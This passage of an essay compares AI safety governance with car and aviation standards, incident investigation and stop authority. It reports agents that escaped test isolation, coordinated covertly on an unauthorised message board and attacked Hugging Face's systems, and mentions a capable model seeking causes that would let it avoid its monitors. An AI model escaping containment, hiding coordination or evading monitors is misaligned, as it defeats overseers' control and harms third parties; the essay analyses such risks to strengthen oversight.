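ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the car industry's existing standards, including the ISO 26262 targets for chips. The car maker has to derive a maximum error rate for a neural network from the hazard and then defend it, because the standard doesn't set one. Suppose the maker of a pedestrian detector identifies four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five types of road, which gives 60 combinations. To show a miss rate below 1% in every combination, the maker needs about 300 test cases without a miss for each, or about 18,000 in total. Testing only the average miss rate would take far fewer cases, but a detector could pass that test and still fail on wet country roads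 at night.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing or a conventional monitor. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The report also considers the component's role. Engineers need much stronger evidence for a network that decides when to brake than for one that adjusts the seats and has no connection to the brakes. A large language model would probably belong in Class III for most safety functions, though a company could still use it where a separate system prevents it from causing harm.

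EASA's guidance covers AI that assists a pilot and AI that works with one as a team, but leaves more independent systems for later. Both the guidance and the draft SAE standard assume that the model stops learning before it enters service, so an inspector can examine the same weights that will be used in flight. *Science of Safe AI* points out that medicine needs statistical methods for models that developers retrain as new patient data arrives.

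Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, but that standard covers how a company manages AI, such as who is responsible for what, so a company could follow it fully and still release a dangerous model.

### Investigations, reports and the power to stop

Aviation became safe partly because independent investigators publish what went wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Much of the press blamed the driver, but Dobbe recounts that the NTSB also criticised Uber for problems that replacing her would not have fixed: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and failing to allow for the way people stop paying attention to automation.

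AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which can compel companies to hand over evidence. The nearest example so far is an independent investigation that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published in August 2026 after a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's agents escaped their isolation during a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. This was a hazard of the whole system, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

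Incident reports can expose such problems earlier. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find out from public documents who inside a company is responsible for sending these reports.

A legal duty to report also captures only what staff notice and admit. Dobbe notes that people avoid reporting systems when they fear punishment or never see follow-up. American aviation lets pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator usually waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional. AI companies could offer their engineers similar protection.

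Someone must also have the authority to stop work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, a safety group made recommendations that the company's leaders could reject. The guidelines of September 2026 give each senior reviewer a veto over a training run. According to 卜, training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. In Control Room, a lack of response also triggers a stop.

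OpenAI has shown that it will stop expensive work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. But the pause came after the break-in, and the people with vetoes are still executives of a company that competes to release models.

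Outside assessors have less reason to favour a release. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. They can publish their findings, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Working inside the company is much better than judging a finished model from outside, because the assessors can see how the company trains and monitors it. They still need the company's permission, which a government inspector wouldn't. OpenAI supports two California bills that could make the arrangement more formal, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

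### How far does the comparison with older industries hold?

A safety case is harder to make for a general-purpose model than for a braking system, which has one job, because nobody can list all the model's uses. This problem is much smaller for a safety case that covers one use, such as the agent in the shop. But the shop needs facts about the model that only its developer has, and Barrett and colleagues note that developers don't supply safety cases for their models that customers could build on.

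Rapid updates are another difficulty. An aircraft design may stay in service for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models several times a year. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a new model can arrive overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. The best protection is to base the argument on parts that don't change. The shop's claim about pricing errors depends on the order rate, the checking program and the restoration time, so it still holds when the model changes, as long as the new agent can't alter the checking program.

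Most accident analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the accident. STPA is more useful against attackers than failure rates are, because a late or harmful command is dangerous whatever its cause. But an attacker will look for a cause the analysts left out, and so might a capable model trying to avoid its monitors. Companies therefore need people who keep attacking the system after the analysis is finished.

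The hardest problem is deciding how much risk is acceptable. British safety regulators have long held that an industrial hazard should expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death of no more than one in 10,000, and aviation has its limit of one in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no agreed figure. There is also no good way to estimate the risk of a catastrophic loss of control because, as Carlucci and colleagues note, none has ever happened. Until governments set a limit, each developer's executives will decide how much risk is acceptable in its safety case, including the risk to people who have never used the product.
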